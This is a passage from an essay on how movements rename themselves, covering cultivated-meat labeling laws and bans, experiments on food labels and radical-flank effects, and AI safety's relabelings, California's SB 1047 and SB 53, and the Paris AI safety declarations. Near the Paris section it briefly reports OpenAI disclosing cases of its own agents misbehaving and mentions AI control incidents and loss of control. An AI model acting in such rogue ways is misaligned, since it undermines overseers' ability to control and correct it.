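Federal judges struck down parts of Arkansas's labeling law but upheld Louisiana's and Oklahoma's. In January 2026 a federal court found that Texas's labeling rules for plant-based products violated the First Amendment, partly because the companies' existing labels did not mislead anyone. Texas's separate rule for cell-grown products remained in place because the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge it.

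These laws overrode much of the industry's work on names. The *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, by Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, lists the words each state accepts. Several states accept "cell-cultivated", but many also accept "lab-grown" or "fake". Indiana will require cultivated meat to carry the sentence "This is an imitation meat product" once its temporary ban expires.

In Europe the argument has mostly been about plant-based food, since the European Union has not approved cultivated meat for sale. Italy banned it anyway in 2023, and the same law restricted meat names on plant-based products. EU law already reserved words such as "milk" and "cheese" for dairy products but had no equivalent for meat. In October 2024 the EU's highest court limited France's attempt to ban words like "steak" on vegetable products. A year later the European Parliament voted to reserve "steak"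 and "burger" for meat, although it had rejected a similar proposal in 2020. Supporters argued that the words belonged to livestock farmers. The change still needed the agreement of the member states.

### Bans on a product hardly anyone could buy

The United States first approved the sale of cultivated meat in June 2023, when Good Meat and Upside Foods received permission to sell chicken. Two expensive restaurants briefly served it. By the following spring, legislators in seven states had introduced bills to ban cultivated meat, according to Fortune (2024). A Democratic senator, Jon Tester of Montana, joined a Republican in proposing to keep it out of school lunches.

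Florida passed the first state ban on cell-cultured meat in May 2024. Its governor, Ron DeSantis, said he was stopping "the global elite's plan" to make people eat insects or meat from a petri dish, according to Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*. He also said he wanted to protect Florida's farmers. Wilton Simpson, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the products "untested, synthetic" in Southeast AgNet (2026). Mississippi's legislators voted unanimously for a ban with up to three months in jail for selling the product. Nebraska classed it as "adulterated" food and made selling it a deceptive trade practice, according to CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026). Alabama and Montana also passed bans, and Indiana, Texas and South Dakota passed temporary ones.

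These legislators evidently did not need the institute's past to make their case. Friedrich's years at PETA were easy to discover, but the legislators' stated reasons were about farmers, safety, elites and the strangeness of the food. In the Dover case, by contrast, the plaintiffs won by proving what intelligent design had been called before. The institute's move from animals to the climate may even have given DeSantis his argument, because a climate case supported by billionaires' foundations is easier to present as an elite plan than a campaign about chickens. He also grouped cell-grown meat with insects, although the institute's definition of alternative protein excludes insects.

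Friedrich's claim in 2026 that alternative meat had "stayed bipartisan" is only partly right. All eight states with bans had Republican governors when they passed them, but opposition to the bans came from both parties. Republican legislators killed bills in Wyoming and, at first, in South Dakota, with some arguing that government should not tell people what to eat. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association said it was not worried about competition, and some of its representatives opposed the bans. Some of the ranchers interviewed in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* (Scott-Reid, 2025) opposed them too. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, represents the companies in court. Arguing for consumer choice could attract such people, while arguing that eating animals is wrong would have driven most of them away.

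The companies have so far won little in court. On 23 March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block Florida's ban. Brasher (2026), who wrote the opinion, concluded that the federal poultry inspection law probably did not override the ban. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal* (2026), he compared it to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, which federal law also permits. Animal advocates had campaigned for some of those bans, so their victories helped Florida keep out meat produced without slaughter.

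The companies' other main argument is that the bans violate constitutional limits on shielding local farmers from out-of-state competitors. In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas let that claim proceed, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban* (2026), and a similar one continues in Florida. Meanwhile Mississippi added a ban on cultivated dairy. In June 2026 Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, signed a labeling law, which is milder than a ban and is named after a rancher, according to *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'* (Giddens, 2026).

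### What animal advocates object to

Some vegetarians and vegans rejected "clean meat" from the start because it was still meat. Friedrich answered in 2016 that the product was not for them. The more serious complaint is that the institute gave up the moral case. The philosopher John Sanbonmatsu, among the harshest critics, thinks that promoting cell-grown meat reinforces the belief that people need meat and are entitled to treat animals as a source of it. Shoppers who switch because a product is cheap and tasty also have no new reason not to switch back when beef is on sale. Dave Foreman of Earth First! had found the same weakness in defending forests by pointing to the cost of logging.

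Leah Garcés, who heads Mercy For Animals, makes a friendlier version of the objection. She told the Chronicle that the institute had been incredibly successful, but asked of its products, "if nobody buys them, who cares?" She thinks the products will fail unless eating habits change too, so her group persuades restaurants and college dining halls to serve plant-based food. She described the group as "essentially like a giant marketing agency" for the products.

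Friedrich replies that decades of asking people to change their diets have persuaded millions but have not reduced global meat consumption, which has set a record every year for more than 60 years. The Good Food Institute's *Year in Review 2025* says that telling people to eat less meat "was never a plan built to win". Friedrich also argues that attitudes may follow behaviour. In 2016 he cited the Belgian advocate Tobias Leenaert's suggestion that people may find it easier to care about animals once they have stopped eating them.

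The first reply is weaker than it seems, because populations and incomes grew throughout those 60 years, and consumption could have risen even if advocacy had worked quite well. By the same test alternative protein has also failed, since consumption kept setting records throughout the institute's first decade. There were also options besides persuading shoppers and replacing meat. Other animal groups, for example, had pressed companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Leenaert's idea is plausible, but it depends on large numbers of people first giving up animal products, which has not happened.

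The two sides have stayed much closer than free software and open source have. Mercy For Animals still supports the institute it started, the Animal Legal Defense Fund went to court alongside the institute, and Mayers, who works there, still posts its news on the Effective Altruism Forum. The institute's leaders do insist publicly that it is not a vegan, vegetarian or even meat-reduction organisation. No one seems to have had to leave the animal movement because of this stance, perhaps because the alternative-protein work had its own organisation and the older groups kept their names, staff and campaigns.

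### Price and taste

American sales of alternative meat more than doubled between 2017 and 2020 and then levelled off. In 2022 plant-based meat made up 2.5 percent of packaged meat sales. More than a dozen start-ups had failed by late 2023, and Friedrich blamed price, since a Beyond or Impossible burger cost about twice as much as the ground beef it imitated.

Plant-based meat had the same institute and the same climate case behind it as cell-grown meat. Its name was easy to understand, and state bans on cell-grown meat did not apply to it. Its sales still stalled, probably because of the product and the price, which no label could improve. Label laws may have driven away some customers, but the companies defeated several of those laws in court.

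Cultivated meat has not yet had a real test with shoppers. A 2024 Purdue University study found that about 60 percent of people would try it, with taste and price mattering most. A better name might raise that number, so the institute had good reason to care about the name, but a name could not make the product cheap enough for people to buy again. In 2016 the institute reported that companies expected to match the price of organic grass-fed beef in three to five years, and it thought matching the price of conventional meat would take about a decade. By 2026 cultivated meat had matched neither price.

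Engineers disagree about whether cell-grown meat can displace much ordinary meat. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study from David Humbird, a chemical-engineering consultant, who concluded that extreme technical and economic problems might prevent this. In September 2026 Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, argued that such pessimism was out of date. Post's 142-gram burger had cost €250,000. His company, Mosa Meat, says it has cut costs by a factor of 100,000, which Friedrich calculates would be around €8 a pound. Wildtype, which grows salmon, says its ingredients cost under $10 a pound. An analyst at Food System Innovations, a non-profit that supports the field, had reviewed five companies' figures and thought the companies could match ordinary meat if they had full-sized factories.

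Those estimates come from the companies and their supporters, and the factories have not been built. Friedrich accepts that money to build them has been "incredibly hard to come by", that regulators have been slow, and that the bans have discouraged investors. Some companies have closed and others have cut their research. A description that appeals to climate funds can bring in grants of a few million dollars, but factory investors want to know what a pound of chicken will cost and whether Texas will allow its sale.

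## Experiments on names and on radical allies

When sales of plant-based meat stalled, nobody could tell how much its names contributed, because price, taste and publicity also affected sales. Experiments can isolate the effect of a name by randomly assigning people to see the same thing under different names and comparing their responses.

### One gift basket under five labels

In *Don't say "vegan" or "plant-based"*, Sleboda, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of 7,341 Americans to choose between two gift baskets from an online shop. One held salami, brie and a feta spread, and the other held dried fruit, olives and hummus. Each participant saw the second basket under one of five labels. Ten randomly picked participants received the basket they had chosen, so the choice was not purely hypothetical.

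| Label on the basket without meat or dairy | Share who chose it | Odds compared with "vegan" |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 20% | 1 |
| Plant-based | 27% | 1.56 |
| Healthy | 42% | 3.04 |
| Sustainable | 43% | 3.20 |
| Healthy and sustainable | 44% | 3.50 |

The odds are the number of people who chose the basket divided by the number who did not. The researchers adjusted the odds for age, income, politics, eating habits and other traits.

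Replacing "vegan" with "plant-based" gained seven percentage points. This is close to a pure change of name, since both words describe the contents of the basket. Replacing "vegan" with "healthy" gained 22 points, but that is more like a new argument, because "healthy" gives people a reason to want the basket.

Most of the gain came from people outside the founding movement. The labels about health and sustainability had a larger effect on the roughly 86 percent of the sample who said they ate red meat than on everyone else. The labels had the smallest effect on the 7 percent who said they ate vegan. Biden voters and Trump voters responded alike.

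The experiment had no unlabelled basket, so it can't show whether "healthy" attracted people or "vegan" put them off. For *The negative impact of vegetarian and vegan labels* (2023), Berke and Larson offered American consumers menu items with and without those labels. The labels made people less likely to choose the items. According to Berke, removing the labels did not lead vegetarians and vegans to choose meat by accident.

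Results from real canteens are less consistent. Sleboda and colleagues cite a University of California cafeteria where dishes without meat or dairy made up 0.24 percent of purchases when labelled "vegan" and 0.19 percent when labelled "plant-based", the reverse of the order in their own experiment. Climate-friendly labels raised low-carbon dishes from 46 to 56 percent of sales in a Swiss university cafeteria, but similar labels had no effect in a Norwegian one. People who choose a free basket once may not buy the same food every week at full price.

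These experiments leave out the opponents who will argue against a movement's name. A University of Oxford study, summarised by Faunalytics, examined how ten start-ups and two advocacy groups promoted alternative protein and how the meat industry responded. The promoters used "clean", "real" and "progress", and their opponents countered with "dirty", "fake" and "tradition". The Good Food Institute's surveys compared names for cell-grown meat without including replies from ranchers, so they probably overstated how well the winning name would do in public.

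### Names for AI safety and its relatives

In November 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often works for effective altruist groups, published three pilot studies of names and descriptions. In one, about 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several ideas and causes and rated how much they liked them. "AI safety", "pandemic preparedness" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" were the most popular. "Effective altruism" was only slightly less popular, and about as popular as action on climate change. "Longtermism", the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, was the least popular by a wide margin. The researchers estimated that about 70 percent of people would prefer the next least popular item to it.

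This was two years after FTX collapsed, and the British public evidently had little against effective altruism. Dropping the name would probably help, if at all, with smaller audiences, such as officials, journalists and donors who followed the scandal. But the study did not directly test relabeling, because "AI safety" and "effective altruism" are different things and were described differently. A direct test would describe one organisation to two groups of people and mention its ties to effective altruism to only one group.

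Another study tested names separately from ideas by showing about 2,100 American adults only a name, only a description, or both. Most names did worse alone, mainly because more people stayed neutral, presumably because they did not know what the words meant. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups. The idea itself was unpopular, so a better name would probably not have made people like it.

The remaining study gave about 1,400 American adults either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. The moderate description of work on AI risk was about making AI safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one mentioned threats that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming, but there was none for pandemics, although the controversial pandemic description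 also mentioned the destruction of humanity. The researchers did not list AI risk among the causes with a large gap or those with none. All the causes appealed more to Democrats than to Republicans.

The researchers also set up prediction markets, in which people bet on the results. The bettors gave "effective giving" a 72 percent chance of beating "AI safety" with the British public, but they were wrong on four of the six questions, including this one. They were only moderately confident, but their record is a reason to distrust names chosen by instinct. Christine Peterson tried "open source" on at least four people before a meeting adopted it.

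The researchers caution that these samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences. Much of the other evidence is private. In a proposal for further experiments, Rethink Priorities reported that more than 80 percent of its projects were private commissions and that its past work included tests of names for organisations. Some groups may have chosen their names on good evidence that outsiders can't check.

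More recent experiments have varied the harm people read about, or the wording used for AI, more than the names of AI's critics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. The risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on the effect of describing AI in human terms. Before and after reading passages about AI, people answered questions that included whether humans might lose control of it and whether safety testing works. The wording had only modest immediate effects.

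An older survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked Americans whether society should carefully manage "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and the term used did not change the answers. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) randomly assigned 250 people to one of five definitions of AI, about 50 people for each, so it could easily miss a small difference.

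As with the gift baskets, the reason a movement gives seems to matter more than the name it uses, so changing only the name may not win many allies. A group that worries mainly about extinction can probably recruit more people by campaigning on jobs, but many of those recruits will have joined to protect jobs.

### The income of moderate civil rights groups

A group that changes its name may also gain or lose from the radicals it leaves behind. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines reported that moderate black organisations had received more outside money as radical ones emerged in the 1960s. Many people had believed that militants provoked a white backlash and hurt the whole movement. Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that radicals bring to moderates.

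*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviewed the book that Haines developed from this work. The book ranked seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, and traced their income from donors, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government between 1952 and 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while that of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines also pointed out that Congress passed the main civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met old demands of the moderate groups.

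Morgan found the argument worth reading but had serious doubts about the data, since 46 percent of the income figures were either Haines's estimates or missing. The book also credits the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable, but neither is among the seven organisations. The totals fit Jenkins and Eckert's findings on foundation grants, although the same crisis could have produced both the militant groups and the funding.

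### Two groups in one movement

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that a group may also turn to radical tactics because moderates are already getting the attention. Historical records can't easily distinguish this from the effect Haines described, so the researchers ran two online experiments, with 1,116 and 1,656 participants.

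Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first experiment was about animal rights, and the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, with some advocating violence against farmers. The researchers varied aims and tactics separately, so some participants read about peaceful abolitionists and others about violent reformers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

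The second experiment used the same design for climate groups. In different versions, the first group wanted to end fossil fuel use either over 15 years or within one year, and it either marched or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully in every version.

| Rating of the peaceful second group | After a peaceful first group | After a violent first group |
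|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 53.78 | 59.02 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group (100-point scale) | 48.88 | 53.13 |

The researchers explain the gain as a contrast effect. In the climate experiment, people who had just read about peaceful marches rated Global Warming Warning's tactics at 19 out of 100 for radicalism, while those who had just read about stone-throwing rated the same tactics at 15. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more easily with a group that seems reasonable. Identification rose from 54 to 59, and support from 69 to 73. If people had instead judged the peaceful group by its association with the radical one, which psychologists call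 assimilation, its radicalism score would have gone above 19 and its support below 69.

The effect was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The violent group lost far more support than the peaceful one gained. In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the violent group by 0.95 points and raised support for the peaceful group by 0.24. Support for broader aims, such as eating less meat or adopting climate policies, did not fall. Republicans and Democrats showed the same effect.

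Simpson and colleagues concede that having people read about the two groups one after the other favoured contrast. They think the peaceful group, which never denounced the violent one, might have gained more if it had. They also expect that opponents could reduce or reverse the gain by persuading the public that the two groups are one. Opponents of a renamed group use the same tactic when they call it by its old name.

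### What extreme protest costs

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers seems to point the other way. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in all according to the psychology site Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when its activists used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. This held even when they agreed with the activists. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives turned against anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic, and liberals against protesters who blocked cars carrying Trump supporters.

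The findings on support for groups are compatible, because the 2020 experiments measured support for the movement that used the tactics, while the 2022 experiments measured support for a peaceful group with the same cause. The findings on support for the cause are harder to reconcile. Participants in the 2022 experiments may have kept their sympathy for the cause because they had also read about the peaceful group.

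Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff also surveyed 121 activists, all but seven of whom were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. These activists believed such tactics would win popular support. So if radicals help moderates, they probably don't intend to do it by making themselves unpopular.

### Smaller effects in America than in Britain

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect in two countries with invented newspaper articles about a movement with two groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third a peaceful main group had a violent flank. The 485 British participants read about protests at a fictional university that had cut back plant-based catering. In the version where both groups were violent, the main group occupied the canteen and harassed people who were eating meat (Faunalytics, *The Influence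 Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*). The peaceful main group won more support when its flank was violent than when both groups were peaceful.

The 455 American participants read about a campaign against fracking in Utah. The moderates' gain was not statistically significant, but the violent flank had less support when paired with a peaceful group than with another violent one. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

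Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, set out to repeat the American study. Kane reports that the moderates gained 0.50 standard deviations in Britain and 0.16 in the United States, and calculates that a study would need 615 people per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the smaller effect. The original study had about 150 per version, so its chance was less than one in three. Kane could afford only about 500 people in total, and the October 2025 write-up contains a plan and a ten-person pilot but no result.

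The American result, 0.16, is almost the same as the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. It looks like a small effect in a small sample, and the British figure looks like the exception.

Another difference that matters for relabeling is that the American article described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics, while the British one did not mention a split. Simpson and colleagues would expect a public break to sharpen the contrast, but the gain was smaller among readers who were told of one. The countries and causes also differed, so the split may not explain the smaller gain.

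### Surveys around a motorway blockade

Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey the same people before and after the blockade, and 1,415 answered both times. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

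People were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, and the United Nations climate conference COP27 was in the news during the same fortnight. Someone who followed climate news closely would have heard more about the protesters and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, although COP27 would be expected to raise both. This makes the conference a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The survey also presented the two groups next to each other, much as the experiments did.

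Support for climate policies may have become more polarised. People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth, and more if they sympathised with it. The trend was not statistically significant when the researchers compared changes over the fortnight.

### Radical aims and radical tactics

In the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, whether the first group wanted to end fossil fuels within one year or 15 had no significant effect on how people saw the peaceful group, Global Warming Warning. In the animal-rights experiment, the first group's radical aims made people identify more with the peaceful group but not support it more. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to present themselves well.

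A movement that changes its name usually drops an agenda. Stallman's agenda was radical, but he pursued it mostly with essays, programs and licences. On this evidence, Raymond gained little public support by looking moderate next to him. The Sierra Club had a better chance of gaining from the contrast with Earth First!, which spiked trees.

The same experiments show a more direct reason to drop a radical agenda. In the animal-rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 2.53 out of 7 when it wanted to end the eating of animals and 4.46 when it wanted better farms. That difference is about eight times what the peaceful group gained from having a violent group alongside it. The group's name changed along with its aims, from "No Animals for Food" to "Americans Against Animal Cruelty", so some of the difference may be due to the name. In the climate experiment the name stayed the same,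 and radical aims still reduced support for the group. A group that changed its name could expect a gain like this only if it also asked for less.

### Executives, officials and funders

These experiments and surveys measure public opinion, while relabeling is usually aimed at executives, officials and funders. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines how radical a group is by how legitimate "relevant external audiences" consider its aims, rhetoric and tactics, and audiences can differ. A foundation officer reads strategic plans and lists of board members, and may care more about a group's aims than someone who has read two paragraphs about it. The officer is also more likely to know that two groups share founders or donors, which would weaken any contrast between them.

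Institutions may also deal with moderates without liking them any better. Stanford Graduate School of Business notes that extreme protest can pressure institutions effectively even as it loses public support. A company that wants a blockade to end has a reason to negotiate with the more moderate group, and a survey of the public would not measure that incentive.

The evidence about these audiences is historical. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite a study of the Texas women's movement, in which moderates publicly distanced themselves from radicals and so gained access to political leaders who helped them achieve their goals. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants of the late 1960s went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, and a programme officer described the approach Ford favoured as "rational". Ford might have preferred such groups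 even in a decade with less unrest.

Boris Bittker's letter to the Treasury Secretary about the NRDC's young lawyers is still the clearest example of someone presenting the contrast to an official, though the NRDC also had powerful Republican supporters.

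## 2022 to 2026: AI safety's new labels and new allies

AI safety's labels changed one at a time after FTX collapsed in November 2022, and governments made several of the changes. The movement never held a meeting like the one that chose "open source" in 1998.

| When | Old label | New label | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After November 2022 | Effective altruism | AI safety, or no wider label | Many researchers and advocates, gradually |
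| February 2025 | AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit | The French government |
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | The British government |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US Department of Commerce |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | The organisation itself |
| March 2026 | AI safety | Pro-human AI | The Future of Life Institute and its allies |

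The drift away from the label "effective altruism" is hard to date because nobody announced it. For example, neither Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, nor his sister Daniela, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. But Scribner (2026) noted in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Time magazine had found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders.

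Open Philanthropy did announce its change of name, to Coefficient Giving. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director explained that outsiders confused it with better-known organisations and took it for the private staff of its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, when it now wanted to work with many donors. A dozen partners had already put more than $125 million into its fund against lead poisoning. The explanation does not mention effective altruism, and the organisation kept its mission, its method of choosing causes and its partnership with Moskovitz and Tuna. The new name was meant to attract other rich donors and came with no new argument. Some of these donors may prefer to avoid effective altruism, but there is no evidence that the organisation had them in mind.

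Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, while the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both went on testing AI models. President Biden's administration had created the American institute, which survived after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The new name may have made it easier for Trump's officials to keep the institute, though they might have wanted the testing under any name.

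### What earlier movements suggest

Earlier cases lead to four predictions about AI safety's coalitions.

1. Companies and governments join fastest when a movement asks for little. Hardware makers could support Linux without giving up anything they sold, while the companies in the cap-and-trade campaign kept bargaining for free permits.
2. Allies bring their own aims. A climate fund that pays for alternative protein can count it a success even if farmers slaughter as many animals as before.
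3. Opponents reattach the old name by following money and staff. This does serious damage only when the connection itself disqualifies the group, as it did for intelligent design in Dover but not for Planned Parenthood.
4. An alliance with one party is costly. Republicans ended many of the tax credits in the climate law that Democrats had passed alone.

All four could come true for reasons unrelated to labels. AI systems improved very quickly in these years, and some misbehaved in public, which could have brought in allies whatever the movement called itself.

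### A bill that asked for a great deal

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, it would have required safety assessments and outside audits from developers of the most advanced models and made them liable for harm. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

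Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the law should deal with harmful uses of AI rather than how companies develop it (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). OpenAI added that national security risks were a federal matter. Other critics worried about the bill's effect on developers who publish their models' weights, since those developers can't control how other people use them. Elon Musk's company X.AI supported the bill, and Anthropic came to support it after amendments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*.

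Critics also pointed to the funding of the bill's supporters. One of the bill's sponsors was linked to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that received grants from Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2024) quoted Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who looked at a list of the bill's supporters and their donors and wrote, "EA just doing EA things." Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* called the centre "Effective Altruism-based".

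*The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a newsletter article against the bill in From the New World, made this charge in the most detail. It put the centre's income from Open Philanthropy at nearly $10 million and complained that such groups had "nonpartisan and official-sounding names". It also accused effective altruists of recasting the case for slowing AI as one about terrorism and national security. As evidence, it quoted an ally of the movement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. The institute had said that many people in other organisations agreed with it but gave a "watered-down version of the message" in public. A movement that moderates its argument for officials invites this charge, because members who still make the stronger argument will point out the difference.

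The critics were right about the funding, but it is weaker evidence of coordination than they supposed. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic and helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Yet the institute's president, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of "lobbying to gut SB1047", according to Semafor's *The Brewing Storm Over California’s AI Bill*.

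The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not their uses were risky. Newsom also had strong reasons for a veto that had nothing to do with effective altruism, since some of the richest companies in his state opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. The bill's connection to effective altruism probably helped its existing opponents more than it changed any minds.

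### Three states that passed laws

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 1047 had been called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe what California and two other states adopted.

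| Bill | Main demands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety assessments, outside audits, liability for catastrophes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
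| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |

California is close to a controlled comparison, because the same senator sent two bills on the same subject to the same governor. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, and the second bill's smaller demands explain this much better than its new title does. SB 53 left out the audits and the liability for catastrophes that companies had fought over, and Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature passed it. Newsom had also asked a group of experts what a law should contain. The group, whose leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, favoured transparency.

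New York followed the same pattern. Its legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to lower the maximum to $1 million.

Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped. A demand that a movement drops to win allies may stay dropped for a long time, as when Planned Parenthood took more than twenty years to return to women's rights as its first commitment. The demand for audits returned within two years, probably because earlier laws had given auditors something to check. By 2026, California already required the largest companies to publish safety frameworks. The public alarm of September 2026 can't explain the Illinois law, which came before it, but the models had become far more capable since 2024, and that may have helped.

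### The word "safety" returns to Paris

The main series of international meetings on AI began in Britain in 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit". By the time President Emmanuel Macron hosted it in Paris in February 2025, it was called the "AI Action Summit". According to Olson's *Paris Summit’s AI Pinky Promises Aren’t Enough*, about 60 countries signed a vague statement that did almost nothing for safety, and Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. The United States did not sign, and Britain refused to. A British government spokesperson complained that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", as quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

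On 9 November 2026 Macron held another meeting, which restored the word "safety" and produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish news report, counted six governments and ten companies among the signers and said others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

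The signers promised little. Developers will support outside testing of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements. Governments and companies will explore whether a system for sharing information about incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*) reported that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is weak. The firmest commitment is that developers will build ways to shut down models under their own control, including during training and internal use, which a company can do without giving up any product.

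This fits the prediction that allies join when joining requires little of them, but not everyone joined. Google and Meta had signed similar voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024, yet they stayed out of this one. Neither China nor the United States signed, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

The same president, Macron, hosted both Paris meetings. He did without the word "safety" in 2025 and put it in the title 21 months later. In the meantime, governments had gained more reason to worry about AI. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The later Paris text discusses loss of control over AI and early warning of "AI control incidents". Such incidents explain Macron's change of wording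 better than anything the movement did to its own name.

### Unions, churches and populists

The Future of Life Institute has gone furthest in seeking allies outside technology. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. According to the institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, the first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

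In March 2026 the institute helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Bengio, Bannon, Beck and Rice also endorsed. This time organisations signed too, including the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals signed as an individual. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported Tegmark's explanation that the world was in what he called a "race to replace" people.

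The label "pro-human" can't have won over Bannon, Beck or Rice, who had joined the institute's previous campaign without it. It may have appealed more to the unions and churches, but the declaration also offered them a broader set of demands. The 2025 call had a single demand, while the declaration has more than thirty principles, only one of which would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Under others, AI should not supplant family and faith communities, companies should share the prosperity it creates, and the government should not bail them out. Adding these demands was frame extension, as was making the business case for open source.

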